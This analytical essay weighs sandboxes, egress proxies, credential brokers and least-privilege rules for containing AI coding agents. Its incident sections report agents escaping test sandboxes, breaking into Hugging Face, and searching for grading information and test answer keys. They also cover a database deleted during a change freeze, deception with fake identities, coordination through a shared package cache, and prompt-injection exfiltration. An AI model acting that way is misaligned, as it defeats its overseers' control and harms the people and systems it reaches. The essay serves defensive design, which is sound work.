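Ng and colleagues collected 52 public incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and asked whether a layered harness would have prevented each one. They classified 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident involved CICERO, Meta's program for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and they attributed it mainly to the model's internal goals.

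The figure of 40 is hard to take at face value, because the people who coded the incidents were also arguing for the controls. They knew how each incident had unfolded when they judged whether a missing or failed control would have worked. They also assumed a "functional" layer. If that means a filter that catches the attack, almost any injection counts as preventable, but real filters miss some. The paper's main text gives no measure of agreement between independent coders. Ng and colleagues did release their rules and their decision on each case, so others can repeat the exercise, and they describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern rather than causal proof for every incident.

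Even if other coders moved half of the 40 cases to "partly preventable", outside controls would still have helped in 51 of 52. A larger problem is that the survey does not record whether restricting the agent would have worked as well. In one case, a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. A permission gate could have stopped it, but so could removing the agent's database access. The harness that Ng and colleagues recommend also includes a list of permitted tools, which can restrict the agent under the definition used here. The survey therefore supports having controls outside the model, but it gives little reason to avoid restricting the agent.

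Experiments can avoid the hindsight problem by running the same agents with and without a control in place. Dhuri's test was small, but it measured the gate's effect directly.

### Will better models make the limits unnecessary?

One objection to outside limits is that they may turn out to be a temporary fix that companies will later regret building if models keep improving. Injection rates are falling, and Opus 5 resisted the browser attacks in all 129 scenarios. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond the boundaries it has been given.

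A limit is worth keeping while *pD* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that a task causes a failure the limit would have stopped, *D* is the damage and *c* is the cost of the limit per task. If losing the orders would cost $1,000,000 and the limit costs $10 per task in delay and upkeep, the shop should keep the limit unless the model is reliable enough that *p* is below one in 100,000.

Tests can rarely establish a rate that low. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, counting each as one trial, that is 2.3%. Showing that *p* is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Those trials would all have to be representative of the shop's real work, which is hard to ensure because attackers do not choose their methods at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges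 that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". With a fixed rule, by contrast, the shop can check the database account's permissions to see whether the account can delete tables.

Some failures would also persist with a much better model, because they begin with false or missing information. The employee who pasted in the phishing prompt did ask Claude to run it. In the security tests, Claude had been told that it had no internet access. A better model might become suspicious in such cases, but it cannot always find out the truth from inside a task.

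Better models can also make external limits more important. Anthropic's experience shows that people give more reliable agents more access, and that more capable agents are better at getting past weak barriers. OpenAI writes that preparing Astra for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) argues that better models need stronger harnesses. It cites an incident in July in which a frontier laboratory's agents escaped a test sandbox and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Improvement is also uneven. In Anthropic's agent tests without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

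The objection is right about limits that cost a lot and prevent little. Microsoft expects that a smarter model will be able to take more actions without human approval, and the shop could reasonably stop reviewing every edit to a test file, since it can undo those edits in seconds. But on the live orders table, a limit that costs $10 per task pays for itself if it prevents one disaster in 100,000 tasks.

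## How a runtime holds a fully capable agent

The shop's engineers can decide that an agent must never delete the live orders, send customer data to strangers or copy a password, but these rules have no effect unless software blocks the attempt. Runtimes mostly enforce such rules with four mechanisms. Isolation separates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. File rules determine what those commands can read and change, and egress control limits which outside addresses they can contact. A credential broker lets them log in to services without holding a password. Companies combine the four because each has gaps that the others can partly cover.

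### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A harness can try to determine whether a command is safe by checking its text. Snowflake, a data company, did this in its Cortex agent, which treated commands built on a simple file-printing tool as safe and ran them without asking for approval. But one shell command can contain others, and the security firm PromptArmor showed that text hidden in a code repository could get the agent to download and run malware this way. Snowflake has since fixed the fault. Willison (2026), a software developer who discusses the case on a blog, distrusts all such lists of safe commands and prefers to assume that a command may do anything its process is permitted to do, which means that the limits should be placed on the process.

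Isolation methods differ mainly in how they treat the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file or use the network. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Willison, 2026) summarises the main types from a guide by Luis Cardoso.

A process sandbox runs a command on the user's machine, but the kernel refuses some of the command's requests. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the restrictions pass to every process the command starts, so a test program cannot escape them by launching another program. Tools for this include Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent use the developer's compilers and settings. However, the command shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a kernel flaw could let it out. Some developer tools also fail inside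 a sandbox. macOS does not allow one sandbox within another, and Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* reports that Apple's build tools, which sandbox themselves, stopped working in a sandbox for agents until the sandbox's developer found a workaround.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and of the other running processes. It hides the host's files unless someone shares them, but programs inside it still use the host's kernel. gVisor adds protection by handling most of a container's kernel requests in a separate program, so fewer reach the real kernel. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in claude.ai, its chat product, in gVisor containers on its own servers. Since no code runs on the user's computer, the company is protecting its own infrastructure and keeping customers safe from one another. The agent is less useful in this setup because it has no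 lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Even a command that takes over that kernel has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine. Microsoft chose virtual machines for Azure SRE Agent because it did not want arbitrary code from a model to share the host's kernel. Each agent gets a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts fast enough for interactive use. Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working if the agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine.

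Virtual machines take longer to start, and they separate the agent from the environment it is supposed to work in. OpenAI considered using Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, for Codex. Wiesen rejected it because Codex needs the developer's actual code and tools, and because Windows Home does not include Windows Sandbox.

The same isolation can keep a company's security staff from seeing what happens inside the virtual machine. Many firms install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors a computer's processes for signs of an attack, but Cowork appears to it as a single opaque process. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. If an agent in the virtual machine began corrupting a folder of invoices overnight, the firm might learn of it only from the next morning's logs.

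### Which files a command can reach

Sandboxes for coding agents usually restrict writing more than reading. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder, and Claude Code's sandbox is similar. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the readable files include those that hold login keys for other machines and for Amazon's cloud. Claude gave away the same kind of file in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Commands also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables, the named settings that a program passes to the programs it starts.

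Broad read access is convenient because compilers and package managers look for settings and libraries all over a disk. But it leaves the network rules as the only protection against leaks. Users can add protection by naming files that commands must not read, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same option for Codex.

On Windows, Codex enforces its write rule by creating an artificial identity for the sandbox. The operating system allows a write only if both the user's account and this identity have permission. Codex gives the identity access to the project folder, except for the subfolders that hold the project's version records and the agent's settings. Without this exception, a command could loosen the agent's rules for later sessions. Wiesen notes that setup can be slow in a large project, because Windows stores these permissions on the real files, and that rules that are too tight make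 the agent ask for approval constantly.

A virtual machine starts with none of the user's files, and the user or an administrator mounts the folders it can access. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The shop could mount its code as read-write and its copy of the orders as read-only. The agent could then load the orders into a scratch database inside the virtual machine and try the migration there repeatedly without damaging the copy. A shortcut inside an approved folder can point to a file elsewhere, so Anthropic advises resolving the shortcut and then checking the file's real location.

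File rules work only if they cover every way an agent can reach a file. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, while the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules. Anthropic warns that if an engineer hides a password file only from shell commands, the built-in reading tool can still open it. Hooks, which are commands that a project's settings run automatically at certain moments, also operate outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

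One of Claude Code's more serious design faults was that, when a developer opened a project, it read the project's settings, including any hooks, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. A malicious hook in a shared repository could therefore run on the computer of someone who had only meant to look at the code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that worked before the user had agreed to anything. It fixed the fault by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the folder before reading or running the project's settings. However, a developer who accepts a malicious project still gives its hooks full access.

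### Network access denied by default

When network access is denied by default, an agent's commands cannot reach the internet directly. If the user permits some connections, requests go through a proxy, a program that checks each requested address against a list and forwards or refuses the request. In Claude Code's sandbox, the list starts empty. Codex keeps the network off until the user enables it, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* specifies that rules about destinations also apply to the scripts and programs a command starts.

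The network block has to be enforced where a command cannot bypass it, as OpenAI found on Windows. Its first version, which needed no administrator rights, changed environment variables so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but a program that ignored those variables or opened its own connection still got through. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory", and like a rule in a prompt, it worked only on programs that complied.

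The second version uses the Windows firewall. The firewall could not single out Codex's commands while they ran under the developer's own account, so Codex now creates two extra accounts, one with network access and one without, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the second. This enforces the network limit but makes the product more complicated. Someone with administrator rights has to approve the setup, and Codex has to grant the new accounts access to the folders they need, because one Windows user cannot normally read another's files.

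Blocking the network also interrupts ordinary work, since building software often involves downloading libraries. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to go beyond the sandbox. They say such actions are often mundane network calls or simple scripts.

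Limiting an agent to a few trusted domains can still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its approved list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

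Anthropic now regards each entry on the list as a "capability grant" and no longer thinks of the list as a filter on destinations, because approving a domain approves every function that anyone can reach there. The shop might approve a code-hosting site so its agent can download a library, but the site also accepts uploads, including to accounts unconnected to the shop. Downloads and uploads go to the same permitted address, so the proxy allows both.

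Willison describes a similar weakness in ChatGPT's web page, which accepted scripts from only a handful of domains, including YouTube. The security firm Parameter Labs found that a YouTube function could return a script chosen by an attacker, and used this as one step in an attack that exposed users' private data. OpenAI has fixed the weakness.

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, which inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key now fails. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a request that has reached the servers can't be distinguished from any other customer's. This solves the problem for one service, but every other domain on a company's list needs to be checked for the same problem, and many services offer far more functions than an agent needs.

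Agents in separate sandboxes can still communicate if they can write to a shared package cache, a common store of downloaded software libraries. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a case in which agents discovered that they could leave instructions for one another in such a cache, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Read-only access to the cache would have prevented this.

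### One code push through a credential broker

An address list gives limited protection against password theft, because an agent often needs to reach the same services to which a thief would send the passwords. Microsoft therefore keeps real credentials out of the sandbox. Suppose the shop's agent ran on Microsoft's system and had repaired the migration. It now has to push, or send, the new file to a branch of the company's GitHub repository. A branch is a separate line of work that an engineer can review before it joins the main code.

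1. The agent runs the ordinary push command inside its microVM. Git, the program that manages the code, asks for a login in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is useless as a password.
2. Git sends its request, which has to pass through a proxy outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now running, that the request is going to the approved repository, that the operation is the approved push to that branch, and that the handle has not served before.
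4. If every check succeeds, the proxy adds a short-lived real token to the request and forwards it to GitHub. The handle then stops working.

The token never enters the microVM's files or memory, the logs, or the model's prompt. A malicious library that copied the handle could not use it for another repository or a second push. The broker also renews expired tokens outside the microVM, so the agent has no reason to rebuild the login procedure as it did in Microsoft's early test. The shop's developers can keep their usual tools, since git and the cloud providers' command-line programs request a login as before.

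Simpler brokers check less. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison describes, code receives a placeholder instead of a secret key, and a proxy substitutes the real key in requests to a host the developer has named. Malicious code cannot steal the key, but while the sandbox is running, it could still use the key for anything the key permits on that host. Microsoft's limits on the operation and the number of uses are much tighter, but they require the proxy to identify what a request to each service would do.

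A broker of this kind would not by itself have prevented the Cowork leak, because the attacker supplied the key. To stop that, a proxy must also reject credentials it did not issue, as Anthropic's repaired version does. The broker also doesn't check the code in an approved push. If the new migration would erase half the customers' addresses, it still reaches the branch, and an engineer or a test has to catch it there. Secrets stored in files as plain text, like the one Azure SRE Agent memorised, also bypass the broker.

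Brokers and filtering proxies tend to be new software, and attackers have spent much longer testing the established components (hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's own filters). In Anthropic's experience, the established components held up, while the company's custom proxy failed. A company that builds its own broker should therefore expect to find faults in the part that handles its most valuable secrets.

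### The whole agent inside, or only its commands

Engineers also have to decide whether to put the whole agent, including the harness, in the sandbox or keep the harness outside and send in only the commands.

Putting everything inside one boundary is simpler, and that boundary then covers all the agent's tools. Cowork began this way. The drawback, as in Microsoft's early design, is that the model's code runs beside the program that governs it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists further problems with hosted agents that share a container with their code: the model can't begin reasoning until the container has started, and the whole run is lost if the container fails.

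Anthropic separated the harness from the sandbox in its hosted Managed Agents. Arcade, which sells tools for agents, explains that the session record now sits outside both. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the record and continues. The model can also begin work before a sandbox is ready. The median wait for its first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

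Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine because the entire product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Now Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code inside it can use.

That reasoning applies to commands, but anything that stays outside with the harness, such as Claude Code's file tools and hooks, needs its own limits. So do MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. If an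 employee of the shop installed one that was logged in to the live database, the virtual machine would not protect the orders. Administrators have to decide which servers to allow, and a server can change after they approve it. Microsoft recently closed a gap that let an MCP server expand what it offered after the company had approved it.

Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, also keeps the agent outside the sandbox, because an agent inside it can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and a boundary around the commands alone is easier to define and audit. The setup for Pi, one of the supported agents, replaces the agent's built-in tools with versions that work through the sandbox. This prevents the bypass that Claude Code's file tools allow.

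There is a strong case for keeping the harness outside the sandbox when an agent handles production systems, because the harness holds the policy and arranges access to credentials. The benefit depends on routing every tool through an enforced limit, and missing a single tool can undo it.

### Designs for different users

The main products combine these mechanisms differently.

| Design | Boundary | Files within reach | Main cost |
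|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files only | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Reads most of the disk, writes in the project | Users have to judge exceptions |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's machine | Folders the user mounts | Slower start, no live view for security software |
| Codex | Process sandbox on the user's machine | Reads most of the disk, writes in the project | Complicated setup on Windows |
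| Willison's external sandboxes | Linux virtual machine, separate from the agent | Folders the user mounts | Commands run in Linux, even on a Mac |

Anthropic's three designs reflect how well each product's users can supervise an agent. Developers who use Claude Code can usually read a shell command and decide whether to allow an exception. Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge such commands, so it gives them a fixed boundary. Users' ability to supervise matters little on claude.ai, because the code never touches their machines.

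OpenAI built the Codex sandbox for people who want an agent in their existing environment. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it applies the user's file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. The sandbox is one part of a layered defence, and according to Bolin, the foundation of that defence is still training and alignment. OpenAI also offers the sandbox as a separate command, which a developer can use to confine an MCP server.

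Willison wanted the boundary to be independent of any one agent or model. One of the three prototypes emulates a whole computer in WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation. Another uses Apple's container software, and the third uses QEMU, an established program for running virtual machines. All three accept commands in the same form, so Claude Code, Codex and Pi can each work with any of them. The sandbox can access only the mounted folders, has no network access unless the user turns on a proxy, and can add keys to requests without revealing them. Willison wanted to try small models that run on a personal computer. These models make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

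Products also differ in whether the sandbox is on by default. OpenAI's Codex sandbox is, though a user can remove it by choosing full access. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and even when it is on, Claude can ask to run a command outside it unless the user selects a stricter setting. The sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is also off by default.

An operating system may be unable to enforce a sandbox that the user has turned on. If so, GitHub (2026) makes the command fail with an error. Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there without one, so Anthropic directs Windows users who want a sandbox to run Claude Code inside Windows' built-in Linux system.

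## The case for limiting what agents can do

Even a sandbox that is switched on can have flaws, and security engineers were planning for such flaws decades before anyone ran an AI agent. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder reported that every attempt they reviewed to break into a large number of general-purpose computer systems had succeeded. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they proposed eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

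Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. The main benefit is that an accident or error can do less damage. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to audit after someone misuses a privilege. Another principle, credited to E. Glaser (1965), is to start from no access and add permissions, because mistakes then tend to be safe. If an engineer forgets a permission, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition lets a bad request succeed, possibly without anyone noticing.

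Coding agents usually have broad access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a newly installed agent inherits its user's access to files, credentials and the network, then reads untrusted text from code repositories as if it were harmless data.

The case for restricting agents extends the principle of least privilege from authority to capability. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about authority, specifically access to stored information. A shop can follow their rule by giving a strong agent a database account with narrow permissions, so least privilege alone doesn't settle whether to restrict an agent or secure its runtime.

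1. Every boundary has faults.
2. More capable agents find more routes to a goal that nobody planned for.
3. Some damage is too great to risk.
4. Nobody can misuse an ability that the agent lacks.
5. Therefore, where the possible damage is great, a company should limit what the agent can do as well as what its actions can affect.

The case for a safe runtime relies on limits that hold whatever the agent tries. If the first two premises are right, those limits are never completely reliable, and they become less reliable as agents improve.

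### Misconfigured and defeated boundaries

In 2026, several organisations found that agents they were testing had reached real systems outside the tests. In some cases a mistake had left the boundary open, and in others the agents got through a closed one.

Anthropic's incidents were of the open kind. In a July statement that Willison quotes, the company said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. Its later assessment covers a fourth. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Claude broke into real organisations' systems with basic techniques, in one case because a company had the same name as a fictional one in the test. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran before automated scanners had it removed. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue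 agents?* (Green, 2026) puts Google's incident in the same category because an outside supplier's test environment turned out to have direct internet access.

OpenAI's agents could reach the outside only through a proxy for downloading software packages. According to Green, they began probing for a way out around April and had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy by late May. They later broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, and searched the company's internal messages for information about how OpenAI was grading them. By 19 July they had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) puts the number of agents in the hundreds.

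Modal, a company that rents out sandboxes, told Reuters that one of its customers had let anyone on the internet run code in the customer's sandboxes, and that an agent had used them during the same incident. The agent did not breach Modal's own isolation.

OpenAI also responded slowly. One of its teams saw an agent's message to other agents in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. It then rebuilt the machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

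Moody (2026) reports that agents in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. A filter on network addresses gives little protection against such deception if the agent is allowed to send messages at all.

These incidents happened during tests, mostly of hacking skill, and Willison notes that OpenAI had turned off its model's guardrails, so they do not show how often a coding agent will leave its sandbox during ordinary work. But even experienced organisations left boundaries open by accident, which is probably the greater danger for a small company like the shop.

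It is less clear how much the agents' ability mattered. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with a suitable harness, and that people are surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. A more direct test suggests that ability does matter. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes an article by the security firm Trail of Bits about an attempt to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber in a virtual machine. The tester had suspected that the model would escape, but how often and how it did so "removed all doubt". The article concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

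This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experience that its hypervisors held up while its own proxy failed. The set-up may explain part of the difference. The tester blames the number of features an agent can attack, including seemingly harmless ones such as a display, so a stripped-down virtual machine should be harder to escape.

### Would a better sandbox be enough?

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to mediate between two groups who interpret these incidents differently. Many security specialists think the laboratories simply need better infrastructure, because engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work. Many alignment researchers think no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, so developers have to make sure the agent does not want to do harm. Under the definitions used here, this second approach restricts the agent through its training.

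Green agrees with the security specialists that nobody has properly tried containment. OpenAI's August report on the incident says the company is only now writing rules on who can stop a test run or approve restarting it. With containment this poor, nobody can tell whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence for the first premise than they seem, because a well-run boundary might have held where these failed.

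Green is more doubtful that good containment would be enough, because useful agents need outside information. Even perfect containment would only force all the data through a single channel, where something must still inspect it. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so another model has to inspect it, and the company has to trust that model. Green expects it to be cheaper and less capable than the agent it monitors, though it would still need at least some fraction of that agent's intelligence. When the evaluation group METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, it found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

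This objection is strong for laboratories that train agents on thousands of varied tasks with hundreds of tools. It is weaker for the last step of the shop's migration, because a service that accepts a single command and rejects everything else does not need a model to guard it. How far Green's argument applies depends on how narrow a company can make the gate while still letting the agent do its work.

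Green worries most about agents that obey the wrong person. In OpenAI's account, an agent had judged that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but reversed its decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs in a container, keeps credentials out of the model's reach and uses a separate monitor to decide which actions to allow. Green praises this design but still expects a worm to hit it eventually. One agent would read a malicious message, follow it and send it to other people's agents by e-mail or in shared documents. The worm could spread this way without breaching any sandbox.

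Taking away the agent's ability to send messages would stop such a worm. But a personal agent that cannot send messages is not much use, so this restriction suits the shop's coding agent better than Muse.

### Fewer mistakes, but more ways out

Anthropic reports that its Claude models have acted in ways nobody planned for, such as escaping a sandbox to complete a task, searching a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognising a benchmark they were taking and decrypting its answer key. These examples support the second premise, but they are anecdotes, and Anthropic does not report how often weaker and stronger models do such things.

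In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured whether more capable models are easier to mislead into abusing their privileges. They gave agents 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data, and 100 legitimate tasks that needed 5.67 tools on average. They then planted malicious requests, each with a plausible reason, in the material the agents read. Every model faced 500 attacks in each of two modes: choosing each action after seeing the result of the last, and writing a complete plan before starting.

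| Model | Successful attacks, choosing step by step | Successful attacks, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that highly capable models tend to be more vulnerable because they are better at following complex instructions, including an attacker's. The results for agents that worked step by step fit this explanation, with DeepSeek-V3 doing best on security. But when the agents planned first, GPT-5 did best and DeepSeek-V3 did worst. The study tested only four models, and it gives stronger evidence that the way an agent works affects its security than that capability makes it unsafe.

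The attacks succeeded far more often than Anthropic reports for its recent models. The experiment used different models and attacks, and no added defences, so it is weak evidence about a well-protected product. It does support making an agent plan first, which leaves the agent less free to change course and cut the attack success rate for GPT-5 by 19 percentage points. But this restriction also makes it harder for an agent to deal with surprises, and the shop's agent will probably meet some when it investigates the failed migration.

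Even if capable agents do find more ways out, they also make fewer plain errors, so a company has to weigh one against the other. Let *p* be the chance that an agent takes a wrong action during a task, and *q* the chance that the boundary then fails. Let *D* be the damage if the effects get outside the boundary, and *d* the damage if they stay inside. The expected loss per task is

*p*(*qD* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

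Suppose a wrong action causes a loss of $10 million (*D*) if the boundary fails and $1,000 (*d*) if it holds. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A weaker agent takes a wrong action in 1% of tasks, and the boundary fails in 0.1% of those cases. Its expected loss is 0.01 × ($10,000 + $999), or about $110 per task. A more capable agent takes a wrong action in only 0.2% of tasks, but the boundary fails in 1% of those cases because the agent is better at finding gaps. Its expected loss is 0.002 × ($100,000 + $990), or about $202 per task, which is nearly twice the weaker agent's even though it makes a fifth as many mistakes.

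The comparison reverses if the worst damage is small enough. With *D* at $100,000, the weaker agent's expected loss is about $11 and the more capable agent's is about $4. The two losses are equal when *D* is about $801,000. With *D* still at $10 million, the shop could also match the weaker agent's expected loss by building a better boundary that cuts *q* for the more capable agent from 1% to 0.54%.

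The example supports restriction only where outside damage is very large and the boundary is noticeably worse at containing the more capable agent. Even then, the more capable agent is worth using if its work brings in at least $92 more per task. But nobody can measure *q* well in advance, since a company usually learns about an unknown flaw when something exploits it.

### When an average is the wrong guide

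Judging a rare catastrophe by its expected loss assumes that the company can spread the cost over many tasks. In the example, the $10 million loss happens once in 100,000 tasks with the weaker agent and once in 50,000 with the more capable one. At ten tasks a day, that is about once every 27 years and once every 14 years, respectively. If the loss would put the company out of business, the savings from successful tasks cannot make up for it. The third premise rests on this reasoning, which is stronger when the damage would fall on people who gain nothing from the agent.

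On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic judged that it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. The company gave access to partners such as Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems first. It wanted better safeguards against dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely. Anthropic later said that Mythos Preview's blast radius was too high for the model to be released. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

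Anthropic later replaced this restriction on a whole model with limits on particular abilities for particular users. *How to Use Claude Mythos* dates the general release of Claude Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, to 1 September. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives vetted security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks.

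Mythos Preview is a good example of damage too great to risk, but the shop faces a different problem. Anthropic mainly worried that people would use the model to attack others. These attackers would run the agent on their own machines and could turn off any sandbox, so a safe runtime could not have helped. The shop controls its own runtime and wants the limits to work. For the shop, Anthropic's decision supports keeping some systems out of an agent's reach, but only weakly supports choosing a less capable model.

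### Whether an ability is really absent

The fourth premise is close to true by definition, but in practice it is hard to be sure that an ability is gone. A model trained to refuse a request usually still has the knowledge to carry it out, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) applies least privilege to the calculations inside a language model, so that a request can use only as much of the model as it needs. Lowering the privilege level shrinks the set of functions the model can compute, whereas refusal training teaches the model to decline without changing that set. The method sets the level by limiting the rank of the model's internal calculations, which is roughly the number of independent directions a calculation can use. The change is reversible, so a company could run one model at different levels for different users.

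Even with such a control, someone would have to find a level that removes the dangerous ability and keeps the useful ones, which may not be possible for software work. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skills result from its strong coding and reasoning, the same skills the shop wants for its migration. Fable 5.1 lost five points on a command-line benchmark because of safeguards meant for cybersecurity, which suggests that blocking one ability from outside can also affect related ones.

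Removing a tool is simpler, but a capable agent may find a substitute. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a product that runs small virtual machines. The agent's environment could not run them, so the agent ran the tests in a temporary job it set up on GitHub's servers. This was harmless, and Willison called it a creative solution. But if an engineer had removed virtual machines for safety, the agent could still have used them this way. To prevent this, the engineer would also have had to limit what the agent could do with its GitHub access, which is a runtime control.

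If a company closes every such route, the task itself may become impossible. Davidovich and colleagues checked for this by replaying the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strictest policy. If that solution failed, they tried to write one that complied. They counted a task as blocked by design when the policy forbade something the task required. The shop could run the same check with a migration that an engineer has already repaired. If the known repair fails under the new limits, the problem is the limits, and a better agent will not help.

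A weaker model avoids some of these problems because it is less likely to think of a substitute. But it also makes more plain errors, so it raises *p* while lowering *q*. It is worse than a stronger model for mistakes that do their harm inside the boundary, such as a repair that silently drops some customers' addresses.

### Writing down the minimum

Limiting an agent's authority instead of its capability avoids having to choose a weaker model, but someone then has to decide what the agent is allowed to do. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors if they have to translate what they want to protect into a very different language of rules.

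Agents make the translation harder because much of their value comes from flexibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels. For the shop, this means deciding which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen, which database a command may access, and how many customer records it may return. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent should get no more authority than that part requires.

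Existing permission systems often give agents more authority than a task requires. In an example from *PAuth*, a proposal for authorising agents, a user wants to send $100 to Bob, but today's systems would typically grant the agent permission to make transfers in general. PAuth would derive the permitted operations from the task and let the bank check each value in a request against its origin. *Authorization Architectures* objects that a task description can be ambiguous, and that an attacker who manipulates the prompt may get broader permissions than the user intended.

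The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives an example of rules that control which services an agent can use but not what it can do with them. A gym's agent was allowed to call a particular address in the booking system, but nothing limited whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox would not have caught this, because the agent was using a service it was supposed to use.

Letting a model write the permissions can save effort. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng et al., 2026) tested this on 120 realistic command-line tasks. Each model read the instructions, examined the environment and listed the files an agent could read, change or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions beforehand, and programs checked whether the model's list allowed the task to succeed and whether it allowed an attack to succeed.

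Leading models often drafted permission lists that both left out permissions the task needed and granted others it never used, including access to sensitive files. A company therefore cannot fix the drafts just by asking for stricter or looser ones. Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem either. Each model erred more consistently in its own direction, granting either too many permissions or too few for the task to work.

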